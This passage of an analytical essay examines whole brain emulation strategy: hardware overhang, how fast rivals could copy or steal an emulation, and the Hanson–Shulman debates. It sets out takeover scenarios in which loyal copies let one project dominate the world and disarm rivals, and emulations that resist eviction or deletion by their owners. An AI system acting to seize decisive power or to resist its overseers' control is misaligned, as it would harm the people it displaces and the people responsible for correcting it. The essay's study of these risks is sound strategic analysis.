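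The value of a lag also depends on when it occurs. Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2008), describes a transition as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, in which the economy takes three years to go from a noticeable change in growth to doubling annually, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. During a two-year lag early in the first period, the economy would grow less than fourfold, because it still takes more than a year to double. During a lag of the same length in the second period, it might grow a millionfold.

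Population figures also overstate how much of the lead remains after the rival succeeds. Suppose two projects each own enough hardware for 1,000 emulations, and one succeeds two years before the other. For two years the leader has 1,000 emulated workers and the rival has none. Then the rival gets one emulation working, copies it onto its idle machines, and has 1,000 as well, perhaps within days. The leader is then ahead only by what its workers accomplished in those two years, including any extra hardware bought with their earnings.

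With fixed hardware, that work is the overhang multiplied by the lag, H × L. The table gives it in years of work at human speed. The bottom row corresponds to the company with $100 billion of machines in 2048, if the 2025 report's level of detail is enough.

| Overhang (H) | 6-month lag | 2-year lag | 10-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| 200,000 | 100,000 | 400,000 | 2 million |

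Even a ten-year lag is of little use to a leader with an overhang of 1, because its emulation does only as much work in that time as one employee would. With an overhang of 200,000, the leader gets 10,000 times as much work from a lag of only six months.

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon measured a lead by how much time the emulations would experience. The United States had the atomic bomb four years before anyone else. If a country had the same lead in emulation and its emulations ran a thousand times faster than human brains, they would have 4,000 subjective years before a rival appeared. A two-year lead would give them 2,000. Salamon hoped they would spend the time designing safety measures for AI.

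Salamon made the figure conditional on plentiful hardware. At the fivefold speed-up that existing chips might allow, an emulation would experience only 20 years in four calendar years. That is enough time to master several professions, but probably too little to develop a new branch of science alone.

Fast growth may make a short lead important even if many projects share in the progress. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* defends this possibility for AI against the common objection that trade and technology theft would keep the leading projects nearly level.

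### Where a rival could get a scanner

Most machines that produce today's brain maps are commercial microscopes or adaptations of them. The German company Zeiss sells a scanning electron microscope that sweeps 61 or 91 beams over the tissue at once. A Harvard laboratory used the 61-beam version to image a cubic millimetre of human cortex. The Allen Institute adapted standard transmission electron microscopes from the Japanese company JEOL to image a similar volume of mouse cortex, and it published a description of the changes.

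Light microscopes for expanded tissue are even easier to obtain. Several manufacturers sell spinning-disk confocal microscopes, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars according to *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*. The same source gives a price of $175,000 to $250,000 for an ExA-SPIM, a microscope that illuminates the tissue with a thin sheet of laser light. Researchers at the Allen Institute designed the ExA-SPIM around a lens and a camera made for inspecting electronics and published the design files, so a rival's engineers could build one without reverse-engineering an existing machine.

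The laboratories are also fairly open with each other. According to Schons, a few hundred researchers work on brain emulation worldwide, in decentralised academic laboratories where careers depend on publishing. If one of these methods turns out to be good enough for a human brain, rivals will probably have read about it years earlier.

Even if the microscopes are standard commercial products, rivals would still have to get enough of them. Manufacturers probably could not deliver 16,000 high-end instruments in a year, and the leader's order might take up all their capacity. The leader could also pay for exclusive supply. Suppose a rival starts on the day the leader succeeds, takes two years to install 8,000 microscopes, and needs another two years to image a brain. It would then be four years behind.

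A rival that bought the microscope would still have to learn to prepare the tissue. Its technicians must fix, stain and expand a whole human brain without tearing it or leaving the middle unstained, and they learn much of this kind of work by practice. They also need antibodies that attach to the right molecules. Expansion microscopy can show four to six kinds of molecule in one pass, and up to 20 if the technicians stain the tissue repeatedly. A spy could steal the leader's list of 20 molecules in an afternoon, but making reliable antibodies for any that nobody had stained before would take much longer.

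### Stealing an emulation

A rival that steals one working emulation needs no scanner. Nobody could steal all the images from a human brain scan unnoticed, but the finished emulation is only a few petabytes because the software keeps the cells and connections and discards the images. Thirty-three 122-terabyte solid-state drives would hold four petabytes and fit in a suitcase. Sending that much data over a 10-gigabit internet connection would take 37 days at full capacity, and the owner would have a fair chance of noticing.

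The thief would also need the program that runs the emulation, enough computers, and an emulation willing to work. An emulation of someone the leader chose for loyalty might refuse, although whoever controls its computer could coerce it brutally. The thief would have only one template and could not scan anyone else, but if scanning is the last bottleneck, the leader would also have only a few templates.

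Theft can reduce a lag of years to days or weeks, so the reverse-engineering argument depends on computer security. Security is central for Eckersley and Sandberg for another reason: they expect emulation to destabilise relations between states if attackers can easily steal processing time. An attacker who can take over a computer to use its processors can often copy its files as well, so insecure computers would weaken the leader's monopoly and give thieves somewhere to run the stolen emulation.

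Shulman's plan protects the file by keeping the emulations on the project's own machines and selling only their books and games, but it reduces the overhang. A project that owns 1% of the world's AI chips can run many more copies if it rents another 9%, but then its emulations are in other companies' buildings, where those companies' staff could reach them. A state that requisitions the machines can post guards, though it also gives many more people access. The leader may have to choose between running more emulations and keeping them safer from theft.

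### Rivals that have already started

Hanson's estimate of about a year and the longer lags implied by the reverse-engineering argument both depend on what rivals are doing when the first emulation appears. Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once an attempt with a 1% chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. Most would run out of money within a decade, and the others would learn what to avoid from their failures.

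Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) reports on a two-day meeting near Oxford at which about thirty researchers compared plans. The speakers disagreed about scanning. Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, thought a project could scan every synapse in a human brain within a year for less than $100 million. David Dalrymple argued that electron microscopy with the usual stains would not work and favoured expansion microscopy with antibodies. Logan Collins proposed combining expansion with X-rays. The participants gave first prize to a plan to survey scanning methods so that funders could decide which to support.

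This variety supports the reverse-engineering argument more than Hanson expected. If the winner uses X-rays and a rival has spent $4 billion on light microscopes, the rival can reuse its chemistry but not its microscopes. X-ray imaging at this resolution would probably require a synchrotron, a particle accelerator often the size of a stadium. Countries that already have one could adapt it, while others would have to spend years building one or apply for time on somebody else's.

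Ideas also spread when people change jobs. Michael Andregg, who spoke at the workshop about computing requirements, is now chief executive of Eon, a company that aims to emulate brains and has its own head of microscopy. Eon's *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* describes its staff as the only team capable and willing, but also mentions recruiting from SpaceX, Neuralink and the Allen Institute. A competitor could recruit from the same places, or from Eon.

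Rivals would also learn from the first success, even if the leader told them nothing else. Suppose there are five plausible scanning methods, only one of them works, and each takes two years to test. A project that tries them one at a time in random order needs six years on average to find the right one. If it learns which method the leader used, it needs only two years. A government that knew only that one method works could decide to fund all five at once, which also takes two years but costs more. Hanson likewise expected news of even a very expensive emulation to attract enormous investment. A leader that wants to prolong the lag therefore has to hide its success as well as its machine, which is hard to do while selling the work of thousands of new employees.

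### Three copied technologies

No one has yet copied a brain scanner from a hostile competitor, but states have copied other difficult hardware. The examples below all involve governments that spent heavily, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary company could do.

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers landed more or less intact in the Soviet Far East. Stalin ordered a copy in June 1945, and engineers under Andrei Tupolev took one apart and reproduced it piece by piece. Soviet mills did not roll sheet metal in American thicknesses, so the engineers had to recalculate the structure, and they used a Soviet engine of similar power. The Tu-4 flew in May 1947, 23 months after the order and nearly five years after the B-29 first flew. Boeing had taken only slightly longer to fly its first prototype after receiving the order. Having a finished example spared the Soviet engineers many design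 mistakes, but they still had to set up the factories and make the parts.

The Soviet atomic bomb took longer, despite excellent intelligence. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet bomb followed that design closely. But the Soviet Union did not test its bomb until August 1949, four years after the American test in July 1945, because it first had to obtain uranium and build reactors and a chemical plant to produce the plutonium. Its first production reactor started only in June 1948. The historian David Holloway thinks that without espionage the test would have come two or three years later, in 1951 or 1952.

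Extreme-ultraviolet lithography, which prints the smallest features on advanced chips, has been much harder to copy. The Dutch company ASML is the only firm that sells the machines. They produce light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second, and Zeiss makes the mirrors that direct the light. ASML had a prototype in 2001, but customers did not mass-produce chips with the technology until about 2019. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling these machines to China.

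In December 2025 Reuters reported that a Chinese team including former ASML engineers had completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in early 2025. The prototype generated EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Even if China meets the earlier date, it will be about nine years behind the first mass production with EUV. Reuters also reported that the team had trouble matching the Western optics. Hiring former employees gives a rival their knowledge of a machine but not access to the suppliers who make its mirrors.

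A scanner made from catalogue parts would be easier to copy than the B-29, because rivals could buy most of it. A scanner that depended on a part from a single supplier might be closer to ASML's machines, and a government could delay rivals further by banning exports of that part. Such a ban is plausible, because Zeiss, which supplies ASML's mirrors, also makes the many-beam electron microscope. But the ban would do little to stop a rival that can get good enough images by expanding the tissue and photographing it through lenses made for inspecting electronics.

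## Whether an early lead would become lasting dominance

A project that keeps its rivals out for a year or two may become very rich, or it may use the time to prevent anyone from ever catching up. Hanson, Shulman, Yudkowsky and Miller debated these possibilities on the blog Overcoming Bias in November 2008.

Hanson's *Emulations Go Foom*, the post that began the argument, predicts that the leading project might earn trillions of dollars more than its competitors, and that a leading nation might even dominate the world as much as Britain did after the Industrial Revolution. The British Empire at its height ruled nearly a quarter of the world's people. But Britain never disarmed the other great powers, and by 1914 both the United States and Germany manufactured more than it did.

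Shulman replied with two scenarios in which the lead becomes permanent. In one, a firm scans people who share an ideology and know how to improve emulations. Copying them gives the firm millions of experts with identical aims, instead of the thousands it could once hire. They buy up computers in several countries, make their own software more efficient and use their wealth to strike deals with governments. In the other, a state that controls much of the world's computing hardware scans only experts chosen for their loyalty. Their copies run its military robots and watch its population, so nobody can revolt, and foreign powers cannot attack without starting a nuclear war. Other copies do research until the state can extend its control to the rest of the planet. The result is a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making power at the top.

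Both scenarios assume a large hardware overhang. With an overhang of 1, the project would have only one such expert.

The many small improvements that Hanson expected after the first emulation would also help to keep leads small. If a thousandfold gain in efficiency came from about 700 improvements of 1% each, a rival that learned or rediscovered nine-tenths of them would be half as efficient as the leader. If the same gain came from three tenfold insights, a rival that missed one would be a tenth as efficient.

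The first team to make an emulation may not be the first to sell one or make it cheap, because that depends on suppliers, distributors and regulators as well as engineers. Hanson pointed to Doug Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who correctly foresaw that people could use computers to build better computer tools but could not turn that insight into success for his own team. Slow acceptance by customers limits a firm more than a state, because a state can use its emulations for weapons research without selling anything.

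### Opportunity cost and capital markets

Hanson objects that in-house research is not cheap, because each hour of it costs the owner the $100 a customer would have paid. This objection holds only while the owner can sell more hours at that price.

Suppose an emulation costs $20 an hour to run, and the hourly wage starts at $100 and falls by $1 for every 1,000 emulations on the market. An owner who hires out n thousand emulations then earns n × (100 − n) thousand dollars an hour. Another thousand add only about 100 − 2n thousand dollars, because they lower the wage of all the others. An owner with hardware for only 1,000 emulations gives up about $98 for each hour of research, so Hanson is right in that case. An owner with hardware for 200,000 earns most by hiring out 40,000 at $60 an hour, because any more would add less revenue than they cost to run. The remaining 160,000 can therefore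 do research for their running cost of $20 an hour, while a rival pays $60 for the same labour.

The objection therefore holds only if the overhang is small. It holds for longer if the owner has templates for many professions and can sell labour in all of them before wages fall. But even in this example, the leader's labour is only three times cheaper than its rival's, which is unlikely to be enough to conquer the world.

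Hanson also argued that if firms gained a great advantage from supplying themselves at cost, they would join huge cooperatives whose members sold to each other at cost. In practice, conglomerates usually become more efficient when their owners break them up. This is good evidence about goods that anyone can buy. A car maker, for example, gains little from owning a steel mill because its competitors can buy steel from several other mills. But in the first months after a breakthrough, nobody else would be selling emulations.

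Shulman relied more on the project's knowledge. Its emulated engineers understand the working design, so a dollar spent on their research should achieve far more than a dollar spent by someone who has yet to build an emulation. The owner also has a reason to keep the design secret, because property rights in ideas are weak and competition would destroy most of the profit once the design leaked. Hanson thought the owner would find the revenue from sales irresistible despite the risk of leaks. The owner may be able to earn that revenue and still keep the design secret, since, as Yudkowsky pointed out, many companies sell a service and keep the program behind it private.

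Miller's point that a lagging firm can still borrow whatever it needs holds only if lenders expect the firm to make a profit, which depends on what the leader does in the meantime. In the example, the leader makes a margin of $40 an hour on each of 40,000 emulations, or about $14 billion a year if they work around the clock. That margin would attract lenders to a rival. But the leader has another 160,000 emulations it could put on the market, and it could threaten to push the wage down to $20, at which the rival could never recover its development costs. A leader with hardware for only 1,000 emulations could not make this threat, because it could not meet the demand.

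Access to capital thus supports Hanson's view when the overhang is small. When it is large, commercial lenders may be unwilling to fund a second project, though a government that fears the leader would fund one even if it were unprofitable. With either kind of funding, the second project would still need time to imitate the leader.

### Cartels of copies

Shulman's scenarios also depend on millions of copies cooperating in a way no human organisation could. Hanson expected firms to choose people to copy for their sanity and earning power, and thought such people unlikely to be "pathologically loyal". He doubted that copies would cooperate well enough to hold a cartel together, since twins quarrel and ideological movements split into factions.

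Shulman answered that a chief executive could scan close friends and relatives, then test whether their loyalty had survived the process. The copies would have a reason to stick together, because they would know that uncontrolled competition might follow if the cartel broke up. They could settle disagreements by voting and force the losers to comply. The project could also delete copies after a limited time, before their values had time to change, and start new ones from the same saved state.

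Twins are a poor guide to how well copies would get along, because adult twins have had decades of separate experience and copies made this morning have had only a few hours. Hanson's doubts carry more weight for copies that live apart for years. A project can start a fresh guard every day because a guard doesn't need to remember yesterday, but if it did this with its researchers, it would lose everything they had learned. The work that turns a lead into dominance, such as designing better computers and weapons, therefore gives copies the most time to grow apart.

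Copies may also be loyal to one another without being loyal to their owner. If one decides that the project is immoral, thousands of others in the same position will probably reach the same conclusion. An organisation that staffs its security team with copies of one person is well protected against a lone traitor but poorly protected against a flaw they all inherited from the original.

If the overhang is small, the project can run only a few copies and still depends on many humans, any of whom might leave or reveal its secrets. A large overhang makes a cartel possible because the project can replace most of those humans with copies, but whether the cartel lasts depends mostly on the template, the person whose brain was scanned.

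In *"Evicting" Brain Emulations*, Shulman argued against Hanson using Hanson's own picture of a peaceful market. He imagined millions of copies of a programmer called Alice renting space on Google's computers. A new programming language appears, copies of Bob who know it can do the same work for less, and the Alices can no longer pay their rent. If Google evicts them, they will die, so they may well fight, and other emulations who expect the same fate might join them. The owners can therefore keep their property only if they have a reliable way to make emulations accept death. Shulman argued that if they have one, a project could use it to control the emulations it uses to create a singleton.

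Hanson's reply, *When Life Is Cheap, Death Is Cheap*, begins by noting that ordinary people in many poor societies have accepted slavery, starvation and the killing of the old, and that most of those societies were not totalitarian. It then lists modest ways to prevent revolts. Owners could fit the computers with devices that disable them if the rent isn't paid, or introduce new versions gradually so that few emulations become obsolete at once. They could train each group of copies in several trades, so that the group survives when one trade disappears. They could also let other copies of the same person own the computers and carry out the evictions. Emulations might agree to a loan only if it provided for their retirement, perhaps as a slow, cheap life in a virtual world.

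Shulman agreed that such methods could work, and asked how likely Hanson thought it was that a secret government project with a six-month lead would use them to set up a singleton. Hanson gave no number, but replied that repossessing computers and checking applicants for a peaceful history were nowhere near enough for a world dictatorship. His objection is reasonable, because Shulman's dilemma shows only that a project might be able to control its own emulations. To rule the world, the project would also have to defeat people and states it does not control, which would require a large lead.

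### Superorganisms

Shulman's 2010 paper argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which it defines as groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such a group can use the most productive saved states, delete failed experiments and reassign the hardware without anyone objecting.

Some people might volunteer for this already. The philosopher Derek Parfit held that psychological continuity is what matters in survival, so a person whose memories and character carry on in a copy has lost little. In a 2009 survey of philosophers, more than a third leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys the body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. An emulation that believed people survive such copying might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's copy as no worse than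 forgetting an evening out. Others might see it as death but accept it for a cause, as a soldier does.

Shulman argues that once copying drives wages down to the cost of hardware, a group that gets a fifth more work out of the same computer can pay more rent than anyone else, and emulations that insist on self-preservation lose their hardware. The members of a superorganism can also agree to limit how often they are copied, which keeps up the price of their skills without a court having to enforce the agreement.

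A country might ban superorganisms, but it would have to compete with countries that did not. If two economies start equal and one doubles every three weeks while the other doubles every four, the first will be 20 times larger after a year. With doubling times of three and four years, the same gap takes 52 years, which leaves far more time for negotiation. The country with the ban might lift it, or fall so far behind that a rival could disarm it.

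In an example from Shulman, two powers have weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would wipe out the other, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. If those inhabitants care about their own survival, none will want a war that each has only a 10% chance of surviving. A superorganism could replace the lost members from saved states as soon as it had built new hardware. It might therefore accept the loss, and the threat of retaliation would no longer deter it.

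The example leaves out the time needed to rebuild. The attacker, reduced to a tenth of its former size, needs a little over three doublings to recover. That takes ten weeks if its hardware doubles every three weeks, and more than three years if it doubles every year. During that time, a third power could attack it. Rivals could also threaten the factories and stored copies that the superorganism needs to recover. But nuclear deterrence depends on leaders who fear mass death, and it would be less reliable if the decision-makers did not regard the casualties as deaths.

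Hanson's published reply, *Shulman On Superorgs*, argues that shared values are hard to maintain at large scale. The parts of one brain share their aims more than the members of a family do, and people in a firm have more in common than people in a nation. When parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change, and finding and removing the differences might take a great deal of effort. Even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly. Evolution has already shaped people to work in loyal teams, so pushing them further in that direction might weaken some other ability, such as mental agility.

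Hanson's post adds that property rights and contracts already provide most of the gains Shulman describes. Before being copied, an emulation can agree that its copy will start with certain resources and end when the copy can no longer pay for its hardware. Even superorganisms need property rights to stop outsiders from stealing from or enslaving them, and once a legal system exists, applying it among copies too takes little extra effort. On this view, emulations might form somewhat larger organisations than people do, but nothing the size of a civilisation.

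Hanson's reply seems the stronger argument in an ordinary market with working courts. It is weaker for rival states, because no court can enforce a contract between them if one can destroy the other. It is also weaker for soldiers, guards and inspectors, whom a superorganism could restore from the same saved state every day, than for workers who need years of learning.

With a small overhang, a superorganism has too few members to dominate, and its rivals have time to find loyal templates of their own. A large overhang could let the first superorganism fill much of the available hardware before another appears.

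### Would a government take over the project?

Shulman doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the technology would leave it in private hands. He argued that emulations would push human wages below subsistence and upset the military balance. Because emulations would soon outnumber humans, a democracy would have to deny them the vote or hand them power. He thought governments would sooner let private citizens own nuclear missiles. Hanson disagreed, because nuclear weapons are useful only for war, while emulation would be one more way to produce things at lower cost, which firms and nations would adopt for profit.

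Governments have taken control of dangerous technology before. After the Second World War, the United States made fissile material a government monopoly and restricted what scientists could publish about it. Yet governments have so far left the leading AI companies in private hands, even though several openly aim to build machines that can do most human work. Shulman's claim was about leaders who understood the consequences. Leaders may recognise them late or not at all, especially if emulations arrive slowly and at first seem like an expensive scientific curiosity.

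A large hardware overhang makes nationalisation more likely and more important, because there is more for a government to seize. The government can requisition computers that the firm would have had to rent, so the same emulation software might run on a third of a country's server farms instead of one company's. It could also ban sales and keep the method secret, which would remove two of the limits Hanson expected on the lead. But foreign governments would then see the project as military.

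### Why anyone would fight

Hanson expected self-interest to restrain the rich and powerful as it always has, and called Shulman's comments "crazy paranoid rants". He said that war was rare and becoming rarer, and that people who thought it unlikely would make different choices from people who assumed it was coming.

Shulman replied that the powerful have a self-interested reason for restraint mainly because they can trade with weaker people or tax them. If human labour is worth less than the food a worker needs, that reason disappears, though altruistic reasons remain. He expected a dominant power to disarm others, and to kill only as far as necessary to stop them developing the same technology. Miller compared the situation to ten people on an island with limited food, where any one of them might live longest by killing the rest. He also noted that war becomes common when people gain from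 it, and that among the Yanomamö of the Amazon it causes more than a third of male deaths.

Humans would still own land, factories and computers, so a leading power could trade with them even if their labour were worthless. That weakens the argument for war, but the power might still prefer to take the property. The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is some evidence that a leading power might show restraint. The United States did not use it to disarm the Soviet Union, even though John von Neumann, a mathematician who helped design the bomb, favoured a first strike.

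Shulman and Armstrong (2011), writing about AI, argue that a large enough technological lead would make disarming rivals much easier than it was in the 1940s. A state that is slightly behind can use older weapons, including nuclear ones, to deter a more advanced enemy, but it may be unable to do so if its rival uses a lead of a few months to advance by many generations of technology. The argument applies to emulations if they speed up research by a similar amount. The leader would then need both a large overhang and hardware that can run emulations very fast, since physical tests and weapons factories would still take calendar time.

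Fast emulations might also turn against humans without any government deciding on it. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan argues that emulations with human psychology would probably do terrible things to the first biological humans they met. Many generations of emulations would pass during one human lifetime, so even a small risk of conflict in each would add up. At 1,000 times human speed, emulations would live through 1,000 generations in 25 calendar years. If each generation had a 0.1% chance of starting a war with humans, the total chance would be 63%. On hardware that allows only a fivefold speed-up, it would be 0.5% over the same period. Caplan also expects the risk to grow as emulations develop a separate identity. But this calculation assumes that the danger depends entirely on subjective time, and some causes of war, such as a dispute over land or electricity,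 would not develop faster just because one side thought faster.

### The arms-race dilemma

In *Billion Dollar Bots*, Miller predicted that governments would spend trillions on emulation once they saw that it would become cheap. The American and Chinese militaries might both prefer that everyone slow down to make sure emulations were safe, but each would be better off taking risks to win, whatever the other did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which two sides acting in their own interest both end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

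Miller gave no figures, but a simple example shows how the dilemma works. Winning safely is worth 100, and losing or a disaster is worth 0. If the winner rushed, there is a 20% chance of a disaster that ruins both sides. If only one side rushes, it wins. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. The table gives the average result for the United States first, then China.

| | China is careful | China rushes |
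|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 50, 50 | 0, 80 |
| **United States rushes** | 80, 0 | 40, 40 |

If China is careful, the United States gets 80 by rushing and 50 by being careful. If China rushes, the United States gets 40 by rushing and nothing by being careful. Rushing is therefore better for the United States whatever China does, and the same is true for China, so both rush and get 40 when they could have had 50 by being careful. Miller hoped that the United States would be so far ahead that China would not try to compete, which would let the Americans be careful, but thought this unlikely given how fast China was growing.

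The dilemma arises only if losing is almost as bad as a disaster. In *Total Tech Wars*, a reply to Miller, Shulman and Yudkowsky, Hanson argues that people can describe any new technology as a war, because every technology helps some people more than others. In most technological races, the loser keeps trading with the winner and eventually gets the technology too. The next table changes one number, giving the losing side 80 unless there is a disaster.

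| | China is careful | China rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **United States is careful** | 90, 90 | 64, 80 |
| **United States rushes** | 80, 64 | 72, 72 |

In this case, each side does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or rushes, so either outcome can sustain itself. If the United States thinks China is more than 56% likely to rush, it does better by rushing too. China reasons in the same way, so mutual suspicion is enough to start a race that neither side wanted. Hanson similarly claimed that total war is a self-fulfilling prophecy once any substantial group believes in it. He therefore urged people not to talk carelessly about emulation as a race, since others might take the talk as evidence of hostile plans. He also warned that governments often waste money on technological races because they overestimate the advantage of being first.

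More generally, let r be the risk of disaster when the winner has rushed, and s the value of losing as a share of the value of winning. Rushing against a careful rival pays when

r < (1 − s) / 2

States should accept any risk below 50% if the loser gets nothing, but only risks below 10% if the loser gets 80% as much as the winner. With a small overhang, the leader has few emulations and its rivals can catch up, so s, the loser's payoff as a share of the winner's, is close to 1 and Hanson's warning about expectations applies. With a large overhang and a long imitation lag, s may be close to 0, and the two states then face Miller's dilemma even if neither initially suspects the other.

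Yudkowsky drew a similar distinction in reply to *Total Tech Wars*, dividing technologies into three kinds. The first advances so smoothly that nobody can pull far ahead. With the second, one side will dominate only if the competitors refuse to share, and expectations can decide the outcome. With the third, the next discovery may let one participant take over even if they all share everything. Yudkowsky put AI in the third group. He had also imagined a state with only a one-day lead in emulation. Its researchers use advanced nanotechnology to rebuild their own computers and reach a million times human speed within hours, which would require factories unlike any that now exist.

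Hanson and Shulman disagreed less about the overhang than the tone of their debate suggests. In *Total Tech Wars*, Hanson accepts that the transition could be fairly smooth if scanning and cell models are ready well before computers are cheap. If one group makes the last modelling breakthrough when running an emulation already costs far less than human wages, that group could gain enormous wealth. If it also believed it was in a total war, it might turn that wealth into an overwhelming military advantage. Shulman could have accepted nearly all of this. They mainly disagreed about whether such a leader would choose to dominate, and whether its emulations would allow it to.

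In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) name two main uncertainties about emulation before 2063: whether engineers will develop tiny probes that can gather data from neurons in a living brain, and whether the culture around emulation will be cooperative or competitive. Of the four scenarios they build from these uncertainties, they consider the most likely to be the one in which emulation succeeds and people use it for moderately cooperative ends.

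The two uncertainties are probably connected. Good probes would help modellers learn how living neurons behave, which could shorten the wait for brain models and leave a smaller overhang. Losing the race would then matter less, and states could cooperate more easily. If the probes never work and the models arrive decades late, states might compete much harder.

### Treaties and inspection

Shulman did not think a race was inevitable, and said in the 2008 debate that an unstable arms race requires either a treaty backed by inspection or trust in the motives of whoever is ahead. Shulman preferred the treaty. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) considers the objection that regulation must fail because countries compete, just as critics say nuclear non-proliferation has failed. The paper covers both emulations and AI designed from scratch, and discusses how they differ from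 nuclear weapons.

Shulman and Armstrong's later paper describes how an agreement to control AI would differ from a nuclear treaty. States have more to gain from an AI agreement, because one more nuclear power does not usually threaten the survival of the others, while a single runaway AI project might. But an AI agreement would be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable plants, while AI research needs only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have to watch both throughout every participating country. Other states can also punish a country they catch breaking a nuclear treaty, but a country that secretly won an AI race might be too powerful to punish.

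Emulation might be easier to inspect than AI, depending on which part of the technology is developed last. If it is scanning, and scanning requires thousands of microscopes, a treaty could limit how many a country may own, and inspectors could find the building that holds them and count them. If brain models come last, the missing piece may be a rule short enough to email, and inspectors would have to find out what ordinary data centres were running. The overhang could also be very large in that case, so a treaty would be badly needed but very hard to verify.

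Shulman suggested in a 2010 paper that emulations could carry out inspections for two governments that distrust each other. Each government would contribute copies of people it trusts to a joint team. The team would run inside a program whose code both sides could examine, and both could check what its members were seeing. Any member could raise the alarm independently. The copies could send only short, public messages, which would make it hard to hide military secrets in them, and after each inspection the operators would return the copies to an earlier saved state. A country could then let inspectors into its most sensitive sites without fear that they would remember what they saw. According to Shulman, enough of these agreements could bind many superorganisms into a single global authority that could prevent destructive competition.

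The plan requires both governments to trust the computers that run the team, because whoever controls the hardware may be able to alter the copies or read their memories. Shulman acknowledges that the method could also serve a tyrant, since a state with one loyal inspector for every resident could protect a liberal constitution or abolish it permanently. The method also cannot help with the race to build the first emulation, because any treaty governing that race would have to rely on human inspectors.

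## Whether earlier or more open development would be safer

Before a race begins, governments and research funders can also influence when emulation arrives and who can build it. Eckersley and Sandberg think emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, while computers were slower, and perhaps if laboratories scanned brains before anyone fully understood them. They also favour open development, provided owners can protect their computers from thieves.

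### Arriving sooner, on slower computers

Eckersley and Sandberg argue that slower processors would make the effects of emulation more gradual, because an early project would have little spare hardware for copies. *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), a paper mainly about whom to upload first, similarly advises doing the research as soon as possible, while limited computing power is still a natural barrier.

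In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg described the dangers of emulation succeeding late and suddenly. Developers would have little time to make the new minds safe, and the advantage of being first would tempt them to skip precautions. Sandberg considered setting up institutions to restrain an arms race after a late surprise, and even slowing the improvement of computers. Both seemed impractical, because few people will pay for decades of protection against something that looks unlikely, and hardly anyone wants slower computers. Speeding up emulation seemed easier, though Sandberg warned that neuroscience might stall anyway and leave the same large overhang.

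How much faster development helps depends on which technology people speed up. Suppose computing becomes good enough in 2040, scanning in 2050 and brain models in 2060, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. The table shows what happens if one or two of these technologies are ready eight years sooner.

| Ready eight years sooner | First emulation | Overhang | Years of scanning before the first emulation |
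|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2060 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Computing | 2060 | 16,000 | 10 |
| Scanning | 2060 | 1,000 | 18 |
| Brain models | 2052 | 64 | 2 |
| Scanning and brain models | 2052 | 64 | 10 |

Faster computers make matters worse in this example because they enlarge the overhang without bringing emulation closer. If computing were the last bottleneck, faster computers would make the first emulation arrive sooner without adding to the overhang.

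Bostrom gave a different reason to expect a gradual transition. Emulation requires massive investment in equipment for recording and scanning brains, so it should advance slowly. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists this as one of three arguments that emulation is a safer route to human-level AI than the alternatives. But this investment slows only the approach to the first emulation, not the copying afterwards, and if the scanners take decades to build, the overhang grows in the meantime.

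### Scanning before understanding

If laboratories scan many people before they have a working brain model, more emulations can exist at the start. Eckersley and Sandberg think this may be safer, but call the prediction weaker and more dependent on the scenario. One plausible reason is that a shortage of scans concentrates power in whoever owns them. If universities and companies in several countries hold thousands of scans, many groups can start work as soon as the brain model is ready.

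This benefit depends on who owns the scans, since a thousand scans in one firm's archive don't help its rivals. It also depends on having enough hardware to run more than one scan.

The preference for scanning first can also conflict with the preference for arriving sooner. In the example above, funders could give laboratories 18 years of scanning by holding back brain models until 2068, but the overhang would then grow to 16,000. Speeding up scanning would give them the same 18 years without that increase.

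### Stolen computing time

Eckersley and Sandberg warn about stolen processing time, but they consider emulation comparatively safe if people can enforce property rights in computing time. One of their scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a post on the forum of Orion's Arm, a shared science-fiction setting.

Hacked chips add to the overhang just as bought ones do. A project with 1% of the world's AI chips in January 2026 would have had enough to run seven emulations, at 20,000 chips each. If it could have broken into a tenth of the remaining chips, it could have run another 74. Some of those could be copies of a skilled hacker, who would then break into more machines. The number of emulations could grow this way without anyone building a computer or paying to rent one. A state that expected a rival to do this might attack first.

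AI has made such theft more plausible than it was in 2014. AI systems can now find unknown flaws in widely used software, write programs that exploit them, and break into hardened test networks without human help. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists two relevant characteristics of cyber conflict: attackers have an overall advantage, and it is difficult to identify quickly who is responsible. Threats of punishment can't deter a thief whom victims can't identify.

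But defenders can use the same AI systems to search their own code for flaws before releasing it, and to write machine-checked proofs that a program is free of certain kinds of error, work that used to take experts years. Attackers probably gain more at first, since organisations are slow to repair old software. Later the advantage could pass to defenders, at least for the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips and can afford to rebuild their systems. Even then, proofs about software would not protect a data centre from bribed employees or from soldiers sent by a government.

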